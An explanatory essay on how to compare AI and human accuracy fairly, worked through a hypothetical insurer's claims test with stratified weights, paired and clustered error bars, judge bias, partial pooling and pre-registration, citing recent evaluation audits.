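In a hypothetical test, an insurer wants to know whether an AI system decides claims as accurately as its staff. It expects next year's claims to resemble last year's, when 70% were routine, 20% unusual and 10% disputed, so it declares in advance that it will weight the results by those shares. The AI decides 600 old claims whose correct outcomes the insurer knows. The staff decide 250 of them: 100 routine and 100 unusual claims, both chosen at random, and all 50 disputed ones.

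| Claims | AI, all 600 | AI, shared 250 | Staff, shared 250 | AI's lead on shared claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 368 of 400 (92%) | 92 of 100 (92%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | +4 |
| Unusual | 120 of 150 (80%) | 79 of 100 (79%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | +1 |
| Disputed | 28 of 50 (56%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | −16 |
| Pooled | 86.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% | −1.2 |
| Weighted 70/20/10 | 86.0% | 85.8% | 84.4% | +1.4 |

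If the insurer pools each side's answers, the AI leads by 86.0% to 80.8%. That lead comes from the mix of claims, since two-thirds of the AI's claims were routine, compared with 40% of the staff's. On the shared claims, the AI trails by 1.2 points, but disputed claims make up 20% of that set and only 10% of the insurer's work. With the declared weights, the AI leads by 1.4 points.

For the last step, let r, u and d be the weights of routine, unusual and disputed claims. The AI's lead is

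4r + u − 16d

If routine and unusual claims stay in the ratio of 7 to 2, the AI leads as long as disputed claims make up less than about 17% of the weight. If that ratio can vary, the AI leads under any weighting with less than 5.9% disputed claims, and the staff lead under any weighting with more than 20%. Between those two shares, the winner depends on how many of the other claims are routine.

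### Why shared questions narrow the uncertainty

The lead of 1.4 points needs an error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference between the two sides' scores on each question. If a sample has many easy questions, they raise both sides' scores, so much of their effect cancels out in the difference.

For the insurer, each shared claim has one of four results:

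| Claims | Both right | Only AI right | Only staff right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 84 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual | 67 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Disputed | 24 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The difference is 1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the staff are, and 0 otherwise. If only the AI is right on b of n claims and only the staff on c of them, the standard error of the lead is

√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n]

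For routine claims this is √[(0.12 − 0.0016)/100], or 3.4 points. It is 4.8 points for unusual claims and 7.7 for disputed ones. The standard error of the weighted lead combines the three:

√(0.7² × 3.4² + 0.2² × 4.8² + 0.1² × 7.7²) ≈ 2.7

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3.9 to +6.7 points. Because that range includes zero, the insurer can't tell whether the AI or humans would do better on its claims.

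An unpaired calculation, which treats the two sides as if they had answered separate samples, gives a standard error of 3.3 points on the same answers. It would need about 50% more claims to match the paired standard error. Using all 600 of the AI's answers lowers the unpaired standard error only to 2.8 points, so pairing reduces it more than the AI's extra 350 answers do.

Pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both sides. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. The correlation between AI and people may be lower. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for 22 language models. The writers' ratings may have been inaccurate, but the finding is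 also a reason not to assume that human ratings will separate easy questions from hard ones for AI.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models. Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and part from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. In paired comparisons, the noise from varying answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question greatly reduced the total noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to reach significance, 8 points for a paired test, and 2 to 4 points for a paired test with averaged answers.

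For human results, evaluators have to average answers from different people instead of repeated answers from one person. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) did this with 300 medical students. The researchers randomly assigned about 35 questions to each student so that each of the test's 1,737 items got six independent answers. This provides a human result to compare with every AI answer without requiring anyone to take the whole test. The participants were students near the end of their training, so the results don't show how the AI compares with psychiatrists.

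Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If the gap between two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 33 points, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 3 points. By the same reasoning, the insurer would need about 7,300 shared claims to have the same chance of detecting a true lead of 1.4 points.

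### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Several questions about one document are not, because a reader who misunderstands the document may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of deviations in the group)²]

Suppose an AI and a lawyer answer eight questions, two about each of four contracts. The AI outscores the lawyer by one point on each question about the first two contracts, ties on both questions about the third, and trails by one point on each question about the fourth. Its average lead is 0.25 points per question.

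| Contract | Deviations from 0.25 | Sum | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Second | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Third | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | −1.25, −1.25 | −2.5 | 6.25 |

The squares add up to 11, so the clustered standard error is √11/8, or 0.41. Squaring each deviation separately gives a total of 5.5 and a standard error of 0.29, which is too small by a factor of √2. The second question about each contract added no information, so the eight questions provide only as much information as four.

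The correction can be larger on real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. The clustered error was about three times the unclustered one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM. That test repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, so an evaluator who uses languages as strata can't treat the strata as independent samples.

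When an evaluation compares AI with people, the human answers are also grouped by person. If five employees decided all 250 claims, the staff's result depends heavily on which five took part, and a calculation that treats every claim as independent ignores this. The evaluator can cluster by employee as well as by claim, but five people are too few for a reliable estimate. The remedy is to spread the questions over more people, as the psychiatry study did.

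Error bars don't correct for biased marking either. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge, and Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that these judges can give higher marks to longer answers, confident answers or their own answers. A bias towards AI writing would give the AI an unearned lead in every stratum. High agreement with human markers doesn't rule this out. Arawjo found that, with many of the usual agreement measures, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

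Arawjo's remedy starts with having people mark a sample of the answers too. Suppose a judge puts the AI 6 points ahead on 1,000 questions. On a random 100 of them, the judge puts it 7 points ahead, but human experts put it only 2 points ahead. The judge overstated the lead by 5 points on that sample, so the simplest correction subtracts 5 points from the overall lead, leaving 1. The correction is only as accurate as the human marks, and its error bar has to reflect that they cover only 100 questions.

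### What published evaluations report

Few evaluations come close to this procedure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline. In 61.2%, the ability the benchmark was meant to measure had several components, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. They also recommend random or stratified sampling of questions, but at least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on questions that were easy to get.

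In a 2023 *Science* article, Ryan Burnell and colleagues urged researchers to publish results item by item. With the AI and human scores on each question, outsiders can calculate paired errors, try other weights and regroup the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a similar case and introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

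Such data can show that a test measures something unintended. One part of bAbI, an older reasoning test, asks questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the OpenEval researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" into another. Models' scores therefore depended on which animals they tended to name as well as on their ability to deduce the answer.

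Item-level data can also expose faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of results across models. In nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had flaws, such as grading that rejected "$5.00" because the answer key said "$5". In one case, correcting the benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

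The main objection to releasing items is that developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The OpenEval researchers suggest holding some items back, restricting access or delaying publication. In the insurance example, an evaluator could publish only an identification number, a stratum and both sides' scores for each claim, without the claim itself. That would be enough for the calculations, although outsiders couldn't check the questions for flaws.

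Shared formats for publishing results now exist, but most records are sparse. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduced a format with optional fields for error bars and for every individual answer. They say that data on individual answers is still rare. They also show that a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify a score, because LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another.

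Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used these records to examine about 102,000 published results. They trace each score to a particular part of a benchmark; for example, GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" comes from the advanced-mathematics part of one version of the test. Of these results, 96.5% lacked basic information needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers usually have no second result to check against.

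Some projects already do part of what the procedure requires. AILuminate gives a grade for each hazard, and Metaculus breaks down its bots' results by question type, using questions that the Pros also answered.

### Checklists for human baselines

Human results need the same detail as AI results. Kevin Wei and colleagues published a review of human baselines with a reporting checklist in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state:

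- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developer recruited them;
- their results, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- the conditions they worked under, including what resources they could use;
- if there was no human baseline, why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

Three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 fell well short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all three developers gave some of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

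Reports on academic benchmarks also have large gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks, mostly tests of questions about images. Forty-nine had a human baseline and 47 of those gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for the people and only one stated their screen resolution. A person who glances at a small image for five seconds can score very differently from one who studies a large image for ten minutes, and readers of the other reports can't tell which they are comparing with the AI.

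A baseline can meet every item on a checklist and still be unsuitable. If a developer accurately reports that it recruited 12 students and gave them no reference books, readers will know why the result is weak evidence of how experts would perform.

### Small strata and partial pooling

Splitting 250 claims into three groups makes the result for each group less certain. Some benchmarks have much smaller groups. FrontierMath, for example, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

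The usual error bars are also too narrow for small samples. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If an AI answers ten out of ten questions correctly, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 72% to 100%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

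On the disputed claims, whether the difference is significant depends on the test used. The AI's 16-point deficit is 2.1 times its standard error, which is significant at the usual 5% level, but it is not significant by an exact test. Exactly one side was right on 16 of these claims, and on 12 of those it was the staff. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 7.7% of the time, as it would in 16 tosses of a fair coin.

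Partial pooling steadies small strata by moving each result towards the average of all the strata, and it moves the least certain results furthest. If a stratum has a measured lead of y with standard error s, and the true leads vary around an average of m with standard deviation τ, the adjusted lead is

(τ²y + s²m) / (τ² + s²)

For the insurer, if τ is 5 points, the estimated average m is −1.0. If τ is 10 points, it is −2.4.

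| Claims | Measured lead | Standard error | Adjusted lead, τ = 5 | Adjusted lead, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | +4 | 3.4 | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Unusual | +1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Disputed | −16 | 7.7 | −5.5 | −11.0 |

The adjusted results should be closer to the truth on average if the strata are similar. But the method would hide a serious weakness if disputed claims were a different kind of problem. Three strata also provide too little data to estimate τ. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of medical methods, describes versions that borrow less information across groups when the groups differ widely, or that borrow only among similar groups. Those versions need enough data to tell which groups are similar, so an evaluator with few strata should publish the unadjusted results as well.

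Researchers already use partial pooling to evaluate AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of AI help for beginners, analysed five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. It chose the pooled version because it predicted left-out results better. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses partial pooling to steady the estimates for small subject areas. It then combines broader areas with weights that reflect how people will use the model and that partial pooling can't supply.

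### Chance findings and convenient strata

With 20 strata and no real difference in any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An AI company could then publicise a stratum that favoured the AI, or a union could publicise one that favoured people.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 strata, each result needs a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant. This lowers the chance of any false finding to just under 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a given lead, each stratum needs nearly twice as many questions. The correction doesn't help if someone tries 200 ways of grouping the questions and reports only three.

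Evaluators can also choose strata after seeing the results. If the insurer's AI supplier merged the unusual and disputed claims into a single "non-routine" stratum, the AI would get 107 of 150 claims correct and humans would get 114, a gap of 4.7 points. With 30% of the weight on that stratum, the AI's overall lead would still be 1.4 points, but the table would no longer show its 16-point deficit on disputed claims.

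Pre-registration makes this harder. The evaluator publishes the groups, weights and tests with a date stamp before collecting results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, pre-registered its own analysis and listed where it departed from the plan. Pre-registration seems to be very rare for benchmarks, since none of Reuel and colleagues' records had a link in the field for it. They assembled most of those records automatically, so they may have missed some plans.

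A plan made in advance can still be biased. A developer that knows from older models which questions its AI does badly on can give those questions a small weight or hide them in a large group. Published item-level data lets critics try other groupings, but it also gives them many more chances to find one that suits them. A striking result from a new grouping is therefore a reason to run another test.

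### The case for one number

A manager who has to buy one system, or a minister who has to approve one, can't act on 20 separate results. Several policy specialists that Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. If a report gives no overall score, readers will weight the results themselves, often without noticing.

The evaluator can publish a headline number with its weights. For the insurer, it would be: "AI ahead by 1.4 points on a mix of 70% routine, 20% unusual and 10% disputed claims (95% interval −3.9 to +6.7)." A second sentence could add that the measured lead disappears if disputed claims exceed about 17% of the mix. News reports and advertisements may still quote only the 1.4, and people who disagree about the right mix will disagree about the headline number.

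The insurer might also do better than the headline scores suggest by splitting claims between the AI and its staff. If the AI handled routine and unusual claims and the staff handled disputed ones, the measured scores imply an accuracy of 0.7 × 92 + 0.2 × 79 + 0.1 × 72 = 87.4%, compared with 85.8% for the AI alone and 84.4% for the staff alone. This assumes the insurer can recognise a disputed claim when it arrives. The estimate is also probably a little optimistic, because it uses the same results to choose the split and to score it.
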